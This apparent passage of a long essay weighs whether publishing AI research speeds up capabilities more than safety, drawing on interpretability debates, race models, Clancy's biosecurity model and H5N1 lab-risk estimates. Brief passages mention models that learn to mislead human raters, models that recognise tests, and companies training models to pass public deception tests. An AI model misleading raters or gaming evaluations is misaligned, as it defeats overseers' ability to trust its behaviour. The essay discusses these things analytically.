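Shevlane and Dafoe would avoid this by having an author ignore both what others have published and what they are about to publish, and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Ignoring forthcoming papers is reasonable because a rule for the field could hold all of them back, but ignoring published ones is harder to defend because attackers can already read them and no rule can recall them.

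A group of laboratories could combine the two approaches by comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date, such as the day they adopted the rule. If they allowed a total increase of 50%, the ninth release in the example would exceed the limit, even though it added only 5% to the eighth. But if people outside the group kept publishing, its members would eventually be withholding results that attackers already had.

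## Does publication speed up AI more than it makes AI safer?

Many papers that speed up AI also help researchers make it safer, so whether they raise or lower risk depends on which effect is larger.

### The acceleration argument

The argument against publishing has three premises:

1. Publishing capability research brings powerful AI forward.
2. Making powerful AI safe takes time, and publication does not shorten that time by as much.
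3. The less time there is for safety work before powerful AI arrives, the more likely a catastrophe becomes.

If all three claims are true, publishing capability research makes a catastrophe more likely. The argument also applies to safety researchers when their results make AI more capable.

A paper can speed up AI and still shorten the time the world has powerful AI without a reliable way to control it. Suppose powerful AI is 120 months away and a reliable way to control it is 126 months away, a gap of 6 months. A paper that brings AI forward by one month and control forward by two reduces the gap to 5 months. A paper that brings only AI forward by a month increases the gap to 7. In both cases governments lose a month in which they could have prepared.

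In support of the second premise, Bostrom argued that safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would speed them up less than other AI researchers. But he expected small increases in openness to affect the pace of AI only modestly, and he worried more about their effect on competition between developers.

He also pointed out that people with different values will judge acceleration differently. Almost 1% of the people alive die each year, and very advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths, so someone who puts living people first has a strong reason to want it soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight cares more about whether humanity survives at all, and a delay of a few years makes little difference to that. Even on that view, early AI might help if it prevented another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an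 engineered pandemic.

### Safety work that needs capable models

One reply to the argument is that time spent waiting for capable models is less useful than time spent working with them. Christiano defended reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for this reason, and he thought its safety benefits outweighed the acceleration, which he guessed was a few days.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano argues that it is hard to make progress on difficult safety problems before solving the basic ones. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on costly human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how such training might eventually fail. More ambitious methods also depend on the same techniques. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which is right. Training on human feedback can also produce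 realistic examples of a failure that worried him, in which a model learns to mislead the people who rate it.

Critics objected that training with human feedback hides problems, because a model may stop giving answers that look bad but keep giving wrong answers that look good. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise have fixed the visible faults in cruder ways. He did not claim that every improvement to the technique made AI safer, and he wanted researchers to show that each project addressed an important failure.

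Safety work can also bring forward the release of a dangerous system. Suppose a company cannot sell its household robot because it sometimes injures children. Safety researchers then prevent those injuries, but not a rarer failure that appears only in much stronger robots. The company can now sell its robot, and it may build the stronger ones sooner. If the same research also made the stronger robots safer, it could still do more good than harm. A fix for today's faults is therefore good evidence of a safety benefit only if it still works in more capable systems.

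### Does slowing down now mean speeding up later?

Another reply is that holding back progress can build up the potential for a sudden jump, which AI researchers call an overhang. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano applied this idea to agents, programs that let a language model carry out a task in many steps. Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they neglected agents, he argued, a small investment later could suddenly make AI much more capable. Improving agents earlier would leave fewer easy gains for a sudden jump later.

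He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 through better agents would later slow it down by half a day, though he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought later days were worth more, because once AI systems are close to being dangerous, researchers can study the real problem and governments pay more attention.

Suppose speeding up AI by one day now gives back r days later, and each later day is worth v of today's. The net gain is then rv − 1 of today's days. Christiano guessed that r is 0.5, in which case speeding up breaks even when v is 2. If r were only 0.2, v would have to be 5. He estimated v at roughly 2 for technical safety work, although he thought it could be much higher. He was therefore ambivalent about improving agents, and he advised against doing it deliberately as a way to make AI safer.

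This argument cannot justify speeding up everything. If every part of AI development moved forward by a day, powerful AI would arrive one day sooner and none of that time would be regained later. Christiano accepted this and thought the argument worked for neglected areas but not for well-funded ones. Companies have since invested heavily in agents, so the argument for publishing a paper on them is weaker now than it was in 2023.

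Some people believe the opposite, that early progress attracts money and so speeds up later progress. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI development were evidence against this, but he admitted the question was not straightforward.

### Interpretability research

The disagreement is sharpest over interpretability. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) set out the arguments for and against and asked other researchers for their opinions. They thought publication was clearly good, partly because it brings newcomers into the field, unless it advanced capabilities more than safety.

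They described several ways in which interpretability could make AI more capable. A finding might improve a model directly, although they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more efficient. It might also give someone else an idea for improving models, and two capability papers cite interpretability findings as an inspiration. Finally, better tools might let engineers find faults sooner and so improve their models faster.

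Interpretability had so far led to few capability gains, but Hobbhahn and Chan did not find this very reassuring. They expected interpretability tools to become more useful for capabilities as they became more useful for safety, so the field might have been harmless only because its tools were still poor.

They also expected a small number of publishing decisions to account for most of the impact. If someone publishes five minor findings and no harm follows, that is little evidence that publishing a major one would be harmless. They gave the example of superposition, in which a network stores many concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. A breakthrough in understanding it could make language models much easier to inspect, but it might also reduce the computation a transformer needs by a factor of ten.

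Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a compromise in which researchers show risky findings to a trusted circle first. They counted general discoveries about how networks work as risky, but not further examples of a known mechanism. Posting on a forum for safety researchers is a middle option, because a larger share of its readers care about safety, though a popular post can spread far beyond them. Hobbhahn and Chan also suggested keeping some tests for deception private. If every test were published, companies could train their models to pass them all, and nobody would have an unfamiliar test left to check the result.

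Researchers disagreed about how much secrecy the field needed. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought the choice of research project mattered more than the choice to publish. In his view, if publishing a result would do harm, its author should probably have worked on something else. He wanted a large field that included academics who are excited about capabilities, and he considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for it. But he thought authors should ask whether a result would directly help capability researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models.

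Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher, thought safety would require a far deeper understanding than the field had, roughly enough to write a program by hand that performs about as well as GPT-2. He expected that understanding to reveal large improvements in capability too, and wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them.

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, took a position between these two. He guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if the field succeeded, it would find such insights before it had made AI safe, and would need to work privately from then on. He proposed a network of researchers from different organisations who would share their findings freely among themselves and promise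 not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought that people who want more secrecy should focus on limiting open capability research long before they worry about interpretability.

Under this plan, it is hard to know when to stop publishing. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post expected that people would often learn only years later whether an insight had helped safety more than capabilities. If a few findings matter most, stopping even one paper too late could lose much of the benefit of stopping.

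Closing interpretability research too early would also do harm. The commenter 1a3orn compared interpretability to the car, which became good through thousands of small improvements by people who used it. He would prefer a world in which capabilities are six months further ahead but everyone can easily look inside their own models. An academic with students at the University of Melbourne added that his colleagues would publish something anyway, so it was better to persuade them to publish on interpretability than on capabilities. That is a good argument for recruiting people who already do capability research, though it doesn't apply to people who would otherwise work in an unrelated field.

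### What happened to the architectures that interpretability inspired?

The best-known case of interpretability helping capabilities began with the December 2022 paper *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, or H3. A transformer compares each piece of text with every other piece, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. H3 instead uses a state-space model, which updates a running summary as it processes the text. For a text of length N, its computation grows roughly as N log N. If a text grows from 1,000 pieces to 100,000, a transformer's computation rises 10,000-fold and H3's rises about 170-fold.

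State-space models before H3 were poor at recalling a particular item from earlier in a text. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had found that transformers contain "induction heads", components that detect when a pattern has occurred before and predict that it will continue the same way. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), the H3 paper drew on this finding to sketch how a transformer solves a recall task, and introduced a state-space layer designed to do something similar. A later paper on the Hyena architecture also thanked interpretability researchers for inspiration.

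*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* described H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical, but as unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter on it said that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. Another replied that interpretability had led to just as few improvements in safety, and that more papers had used it to pursue capabilities than safety. He recommended studying the parts of a model that represent its values, because those findings would be harder to use for anything else.

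H3 did not replace the transformer, but later models built on it. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, published Mamba, a state-space model whose basic building block is partly based on H3's. They tested it on a task from the research on induction heads. Companies including AI21, IBM and NVIDIA have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with the transformer's attention, mainly to handle long texts more efficiently.

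Interpretability therefore contributed to designs that companies now use, which makes the case stronger than it looked in 2023. How much it contributed is still unclear. Gu and others were already developing state-space models when Anthropic published its findings, and engineers could have found the weakness in recall from poor test results. The induction-heads paper may have saved them some months of work. There is also no evidence that these designs have made AI more dangerous, and more efficient processing of long texts has many ordinary uses.

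### Leake's call to stop publishing

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake went much further than Soares, arguing that alignment researchers should stop publishing ideas and results about AI and share them only in private with people they trust. She thought research that makes AI easier to understand or more helpful would mostly help the much larger number of people trying to build powerful AI without making it safe. She also rejected the excuse that a single paper has little effect, because many small effects add up.

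Leake acknowledged that no good system for private sharing existed and that her proposal would make safety research harder, but she considered this better than helping capability researchers. She thought work on which goals an AI should have was usually good to publish, unlike work on how to give an AI those goals. She later explained that she mainly wanted people to weigh the effects of publication instead of publishing by default.

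Leo Gao, one of her critics, thought she underestimated how hard it is to advance capabilities. He argued that most published ideas do not work, that researchers ignore most of them unless strong experimental evidence supports them, and that the valuable knowledge is which ideas are correct. If he is right, a speculative post is much less risky than a paper with tests showing that a method works.

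Another critic estimated that more than ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities and was as productive as the people already there, capability research would go less than 10% faster. Safety research that accidentally helps capabilities should speed them up by even less. But if ending publication made safety researchers half as productive, safety research would slow by 50%.

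Leake's supporters could cite training with human feedback, which some people credit with ChatGPT's success. The critic's calculation assumes that safety researchers contribute to capabilities in proportion to their numbers, which would be false if a single result had a huge effect. The critic's estimate works well for ordinary safety papers, but gives little reassurance about the few that might matter most.

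Leake's own use of the numbers also has a weakness. Suppose a published tool makes every researcher in both fields 1% more productive. In the earlier example, powerful AI would then arrive after about 118.8 months and control after about 124.8, so the shortfall would fall from 6 months to 5.9. Capability researchers would gain more in total because there are more of them, but both fields would speed up by the same percentage. Publication would increase the shortfall only if the tool helped capability research by a larger percentage than safety research, or if the extra progress attracted more investment.

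### Does openness make the race closer?

Publication can also change how developers behave. Bostrom argued that if all laboratories have the same methods, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the lead. He imagined a team that has built a very advanced AI but needs six more months to make it safe. The team can do that work without losing its lead if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, a less careful rival will overtake it while it waits. A team with a small lead could also be overtaken if its safety measures made the system slower or less capable.

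Bostrom considered this the main long-term argument against openness about science and code. The danger may be smaller while very advanced AI is still far away, because early findings will have spread to everyone anyway by the final stage. A laboratory could therefore publish at first and stop later. But if everyone knows it can stop, its openness is no longer a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

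*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams.

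Suppose that none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. Let μ be the range of possible capabilities, and let e be how much worse a team considers a rival's safe win than its own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The team also accepts an extra risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and if that is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team wins and chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-strongest team.

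The formulas give these chances of disaster for some invented values:

| Teams (n) | Range of capability (μ) | Hostility (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

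Publishing test results tells teams about their rivals. In a hostile race between two teams with μ = 2, this raises the risk from 33% to 42%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. But when hostility is 0.5 and μ is 1, the same information lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. A weak team that doesn't know how strong its rivals are takes large risks in case they are stronger. If it can see that it is ahead, it can be more careful.

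The model does not include publishing methods, but this would plausibly make teams more alike in capability (a smaller μ) and allow more teams to compete. Either change can raise the risk by more than publishing test results does. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could also make rivals less hostile. With two teams, μ = 2 and all capabilities public, halving the hostility cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

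These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, and there are no regulators, outside critics or agreements between teams. The safest case is also unrealistic for today's AI companies, because they know a lot about their own abilities.

Some recent work suggests that more information can help rivals slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, because a firm that slows down needs some assurance that its rival has done the same, and it cannot get this if the rival's best systems are secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this problem by assuming that outsiders can see a company's internal capabilities only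 after a delay.

News of a rival's success can still provoke recklessness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people's choices between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race depended on the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. It found that falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that when a company announces a breakthrough, its competitors often rush out their own releases and cut planned safety tests short. A simplified game cannot show how large this effect is among real companies, but it gives a reason to expect them to respond differently to news that a rival is ahead than to news that a rival has slowed down.

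### The case for publishing what AI can do

Christiano's essay on capability information defended publishing measurements. It concerned ARC Evals, a group that tested whether language models could do dangerous things and was deciding how much to reveal. He wanted the group to publish its test results and tasks, descriptions of what agents did well and badly, and even small improvements to agents that were hard to separate from the results.

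He mainly argued that people take too few precautions when they underestimate AI. A company that thinks its model is harmless will not spend much to stop thieves from copying it. It may also assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use, and so trust the results of a test that the model recognized as a test. Governments respond to evidence of what AI can do, so he expected better information to affect policy more than it affected the pace of research.

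People who work with language models every day already know their abilities well, so published measurements mostly inform outsiders. Christiano also thought the people most eager to build powerful AI were already limited by computing power and trained staff, and that more enthusiasm would not speed them up much. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* gives a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. Christiano thought realistic improvements in public understanding could reduce the overall risk by tens of percent, but he had no way to measure this.

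Christiano had helped start ARC Evals, so he had a stake in the project he was defending. He answered that he had supported it because he already expected large benefits. He also expected Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, to oppose publication, even though people badly underestimating their models is central to Yudkowsky's own accounts of how things go wrong.

The argument is strongest for a plain statement that a model can now do something dangerous, because officials and the public can act on it without knowing how the developers achieved it. It is weaker for detailed notes on why an agent failed, since engineers can use them to fix the agent. Bostrom similarly thought that openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify the race, and that openness about safety techniques was clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else.

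### Secrecy and power

Secrecy also affects who controls AI and who can criticise it. Krakovna reported a fear that a few people would control the most powerful systems. Publishing methods partly addresses this by giving others a chance to compete.

But a developer needs more than methods. If computing power is the main obstacle, Bostrom noted, publishing an algorithm mostly helps people who can afford the hardware, and influence over AI will follow existing wealth and political power. If the main obstacle is a single missing idea, openness could let a small, unknown group supply it and overtake everyone. Training a leading model now costs far more than a university can pay, so an open paper on training very large models may spread power among a few rich companies and governments but give little to anyone else.

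Having many powerful AI systems does not guarantee safety either. Bostrom doubted that they would keep each other in check. If laboratories build their systems from the same published code, those systems may all share the same flaw. Many independent developers would also find it harder to agree on limits. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, a single reckless group could cause a disaster. Someone who fears these risks more than a monopoly has a reason to prefer fewer developers, provided somebody can hold them to account.

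Oversight is harder when outsiders cannot see what a developer is doing. Bostrom suggested that outsiders may help safety more than capabilities, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. A model that cannot do a task fails visibly, but one with a rare dangerous fault may pass every test its developers think of. Outside researchers also have less money at stake. A laboratory can get some of this benefit by letting outsiders test its models and see its safety plans, without publishing its training methods.

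## What have attempts to calculate the balance found?

Publishing a result does more harm than good in expectation if it raises the probability of catastrophe by more than B/L, where B is the net value of its other effects and L is the size of the loss from a catastrophe.

Suppose a paper would bring $1 billion of benefits and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. The break-even probability is then 1 in 100,000. If the loss were a hundred times larger, the break-even probability would be 1 in 10 million. Human extinction would be a loss close to that size. Even at $1 million a life, the deaths of all 8 billion people would cost $8 quadrillion, or 80 times the smaller loss, before counting anyone who would have been born later.

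As with the wait for rediscovery, the author needs to use her average estimate of the added probability, not her most likely one. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that publication adds 1 in 10 million and a 10% chance that it adds 1 in 10,000. Her average is about 1 in 100,000, which is the break-even point for the smaller loss and a hundred times her most likely figure.

The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to find, and nobody appears to have published a full set for AI capability papers. The most complete calculation of this kind is about biology.

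### Clancy's model of faster science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy asked whether speeding up science as a whole makes the world better off. He ran a programme at the funder Open Philanthropy that made grants to improve scientific institutions, so the answer affected what the programme should fund.

Faster science makes people richer and healthier. It could also make it possible sooner for a small group to design a virus deadlier than any natural one. Clancy calls the period after this becomes possible the "time of perils" and assumes it begins around 2038. He compares a world in which science continues with one in which it stops for a year, delaying the time of perils by a year.

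Clancy introduces the model with a parent who cares about a grandchild and a child born just as the danger begins. An extra year of science exposes the family to one more year of danger, with a probability d of losing both the child's life and the life the grandchild would have had. The benefits arrive late, so only the grandchild gets them. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%, which he values at 0.125% of a lifetime's wellbeing, and that longer life adds another 0.261%. The costs and benefits are equal when 2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d is about 0.2% a year.

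The full model has the same logic but more realistic timing. Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 for it to reach the average person, whereas an engineered virus could cross the world in weeks. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that something, most likely very advanced AI, changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply, which reduces the weight of distant benefits. In his preferred version, health improvements slow over time, and science does not affect how many people are born.

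Clancy based his estimate of the danger itself on a forecasting tournament held in 2022. About half of the 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods, and the others were specialists. They argued with each other, revised their forecasts, and could win prizes for accuracy. He converted the answers of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts into yearly risks using several assumptions of his own, such as that pandemics killing between 10% and 99.9% of humanity kill 20% on average.

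| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of death per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, leaving out extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Chance of human extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the future at which faster science breaks even | about 19,000 years | about 95 years |

The return compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It would be 69 without a dangerous period. Science therefore loses almost a third of its value under the experts' forecasts and hardly any under the superforecasters'. For the return to fall to zero, the added risk of death would have to be about 0.13% a year, which would cause about as many deaths every year as COVID-19 did in 2021.

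These returns are strongly positive because the harm is limited. Faster science adds one year of exposure to pandemics that most people would survive, but it also makes billions of people slightly richer and healthier for decades.

### When the loss includes the future

Extinction changes the calculation because it also destroys whatever would have come later. Clancy measures the future in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. Multiplying the last two rows of the table gives the net benefit of a year of science on the same scale, which is about 11 days with the superforecasters' figures and 8 days with the experts'. The question is whether that benefit is worth accepting a chance of extinction of 1 in 625,000 by the superforecasters' figures, or 1 in 4,375 by the experts'.

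The answer depends on how much the future is worth, and reasonable people disagree enormously about that. The economist Tyler Cowen once said he expected roughly 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. On that view, the experts' forecasts would be a serious argument against faster science, but the superforecasters' probably would not. Someone who gives humanity even a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy could value the future at a million years or more, and would then reject faster science on either forecast. Discounting the future strengthens the case for faster science. If people's wellbeing counts for 1% less with each year that passes, faster science is still not worthwhile on the experts' forecasts, but it easily is on the superforecasters'.

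Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also put the chance of disaster from asteroids and volcanoes at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% among the least worried. This suggests they are pessimistic in general. In an earlier study, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one occurred.

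This evidence is suggestive at best. People who are good at predicting their colleagues' answers may not be good at predicting pandemics, and one decade of small attacks is weak evidence about a virus that could kill everyone. A specialist might also be right about engineered viruses but too pessimistic about asteroids.

Clancy gives two more reasons for optimism. The discoveries that make such viruses possible may already be public, in which case slowing science would give up the benefits without delaying the danger. Science may also end the danger sooner. Research funding rose quickly in response to AIDS, and about 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 dealt with COVID-19. If faster science brings forward both the start and the end of the dangerous period, that period may be shorter.

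He gives each of these possibilities even odds if the experts are right about the danger. That leaves about a 6% chance (25% × 50% × 50%) that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He declines to turn this into an overall verdict, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience.

The calculation Clancy avoided shows why his 94% confidence that science is good doesn't settle the matter. A 6% chance that the experts' extinction rate is right adds about 1 in 70,000 to the risk of extinction. If a year of science is worth about 10 days of the world's wellbeing, faster science does more harm than good once the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of that wellbeing. But Clancy thinks it equally likely that the experts are right and faster science lowers the risk. If that reduction were as large as the increase, the two would cancel out.

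### What the biology result implies for AI papers

Clancy's model is about engineered viruses and science as a whole, and it can't be applied to AI papers just by changing the numbers. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he left AI out because large companies, not universities, drive most of its progress. His model also keeps the yearly chance of very advanced AI the same whether or not science pauses, but an AI capability paper matters largely because it may change that chance.

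Pausing research is also different from withholding its results. A company that withholds a training method can still use it in its products. Withholding therefore gives up only some of the research's benefits, and it may prevent only some of the harms. AI software can also reach users within months, so the 74-year delay Clancy applies to benefits would be far too long for many AI results.

His policy conclusion is easier to apply to AI publication. He recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals with separate tools, while making exceptions for fields with unusually obvious dangers. For publication, this would mean leaving most research open and examining a few topics closely. He admits that choosing those topics is hard. He told 80,000 Hours that large language models became possible through two developments that hadn't looked dangerous: video games created demand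 for chips that do many calculations at once, and the internet made huge amounts of text available. He also cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to separate secret from open science succeed for perhaps five years. Even five years could be enough to prepare a defence.

### Two estimates of a laboratory accident

In the dispute over bird flu experiments, people started from the same data and still disagreed by a factor of millions, so better data may not narrow the range of estimates.

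In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people do. The US advisory board on biosecurity recommended against publishing the results in full. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the board's reason, that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication". The board was judging publication itself, but it put no figures on the harm or the benefits. It changed its advice after the teams revised their papers, and journals published both in 2012.

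Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that work on dangerous germs is generally safe, but that research meant to create new viruses capable of causing a pandemic is an exception. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments, reports that they estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of accidentally starting a pandemic for each year that one high-security laboratory does this work. They expected a pandemic to kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and gave an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The lower average doesn't quite follow, since 0.01% of 2 million is 200.

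Fouchier calculated that an accident at his laboratory would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is equivalent to once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. The estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

Most of the gap comes from how much Fouchier assumed his laboratory's precautions reduced the risk. Fouchier (2015) explained in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* that his staff did all experiments inside sealed cabinets, handled animals in pairs, wore protective suits and masks, and had been vaccinated against H5N1. If each precaution independently cuts the risk tenfold, six or seven are enough to produce a gap of this size.

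The weak point is the assumption that precautions fail independently. A vaccine still helps if a mask fails, but one badly trained worker may misuse the mask, the cabinet and the gloves on the same day. If six precautions each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, all six fail together once in a million times. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a day when discipline breaks down and all six fail, the overall risk is about 1,000 times higher. The overall risk then depends more on the small chance that the safety model is wrong than on anything in the model.

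The two sides also disagreed about how to measure the risk of infection. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets”*, objected to measuring safety by the number of people with access to a laboratory, because many of them spend little time there. They preferred records from a US government institute, where workers had 3 known infections in 634,500 hours of high-security work. That is about a 1% risk per full-time worker per year.

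American laboratories working with the most closely regulated germs reported no accidental viral infections from 2004 to 2010. This does not show that the risk was zero, because the rule of three gives an upper limit above zero even when no cases are observed. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that such infections had occurred in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that most countries underreport them.

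There is even less data on what happens after an infection. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that American laboratories recorded 11 infections of all kinds over the same years, none of which spread to anyone else. That record is compatible with a chance of spread as high as 24% per infection, and a flu virus modified to be more transmissible could spread more easily than the germs in that record.

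For a decision about publication, the typical laboratory matters more than the best one. If Fouchier is right about Rotterdam, his experiment may have been very safe, but a detailed paper lets other laboratories repeat it with fewer precautions. AI has a similar problem when a developer tests its model thoroughly and then releases weights that anyone can alter.

A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific covered the whole United States and put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research at 0.002% to 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year, still a fiftyfold range. Fouchier rejected the whole approach, writing in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s calculation of risk and elapsed time”* (2015) that he did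 not consider such arguments valid grounds for restricting a line of virus research.

These figures all leave out the experiments' benefits, such as earlier warning of dangerous mutations or better vaccines. Even an exact accident rate would therefore provide only some of the inputs to the break-even formula.

### Growth against extinction from AI

Economists have mostly asked whether to develop AI quickly, not whether to publish research on it. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI could greatly increase growth but might also cause human extinction. The work began with a rough calculation whose result surprised him, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute where he is a senior fellow. A summary of his lecture by Markus' Academy (2023) describes two models in which a planner acting for society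 decides whether to use AI.

In a simple version of such a model, AI makes incomes grow at a yearly rate g and carries a yearly risk δ of extinction. The planner can stop after T years, which keeps the gains and ends the risk. A year of life is initially worth v times a year's income, and each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. The best stopping time is T = 1/δ − v/g, or zero if that is negative.

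With annual growth of 10%, an annual extinction risk of 1% and v = 6, the planner runs AI for 40 years. Incomes rise about 55-fold, and there is a 33% chance that everyone dies. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the planner never starts. The result therefore depends heavily on the level of risk, which nobody can measure.

The value of extra income matters just as much. In the first case, each doubling of income is as good as the last. If each doubling is instead worth half as much as the one before, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. People who are already comfortable gain little from being richer, so they have less reason to risk their lives for it. A longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could reasonably accept more risk than someone who expects only higher incomes.

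In this calculation, a paper that speeds up growth and risk by the same percentage changes little, because the planner reaches the same income sooner, with the same total risk, and then stops. Publication does harm if it raises risk by a larger percentage than growth, or if it makes stopping harder. The second is a serious possibility, because nobody can stop AI everywhere, as the planner can, or recall a published method.

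The calculation also leaves out future generations, competition between companies, and any safety work that could reduce the risk over time. In his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) also drew on a newer paper of his on how much to spend on reducing the existential risk from AI. Withholding a useful paper for safety gives up its benefits. If safety research could reduce the risk by the same amount for less money than those benefits are worth, it is better to publish the paper and fund the research.

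Coding errors can also change results of this kind. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that extends Jones's model to temporary pauses, carries a correction from August 2025. An error in the code had produced a solution that was not the best one overall. With the corrected code, a pause was optimal under some of the assumptions.

### What is a year of delay worth?

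In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) weighs two effects of delaying very advanced AI. Delay gives safety researchers more time, but it may also prolong other threats to humanity that the AI might have ended. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks, and to raise it if the AI risk is low.

As a rough test, if advanced AI would end other threats of extinction, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI by more than about the yearly risk from those other threats. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates imply that this yearly risk is about 0.08%. A year of extra safety work would therefore need to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.08 percentage points, which is a modest requirement for anyone who thinks that risk is 10%. However, Ord's figures are personal judgements,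 and the test doesn't account for whether people would use the extra year well.

For someone who counts only people alive today, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay is about nine times as large as on the other view. About 0.75% of people alive today die each year. On the extreme assumption that advanced AI would end all those deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting. Neither threshold is an estimate of how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

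### Guesses about publication

The closest figures for publication itself come from informal arguments among AI safety researchers. In the 2023 debate over interpretability, one participant guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%. He thought this could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is. He also said it was reasonable to think such norms hardly mattered.

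His opponent doubted that more than a few individuals had a substantial effect on capabilities, but agreed that norms could have one. The opponent thought the cautious norms under discussion would make extinction more likely on balance, because they would also slow interpretability research. The two roughly agreed that a policy could matter even where a single paper did not, but disagreed about whether these norms would help.

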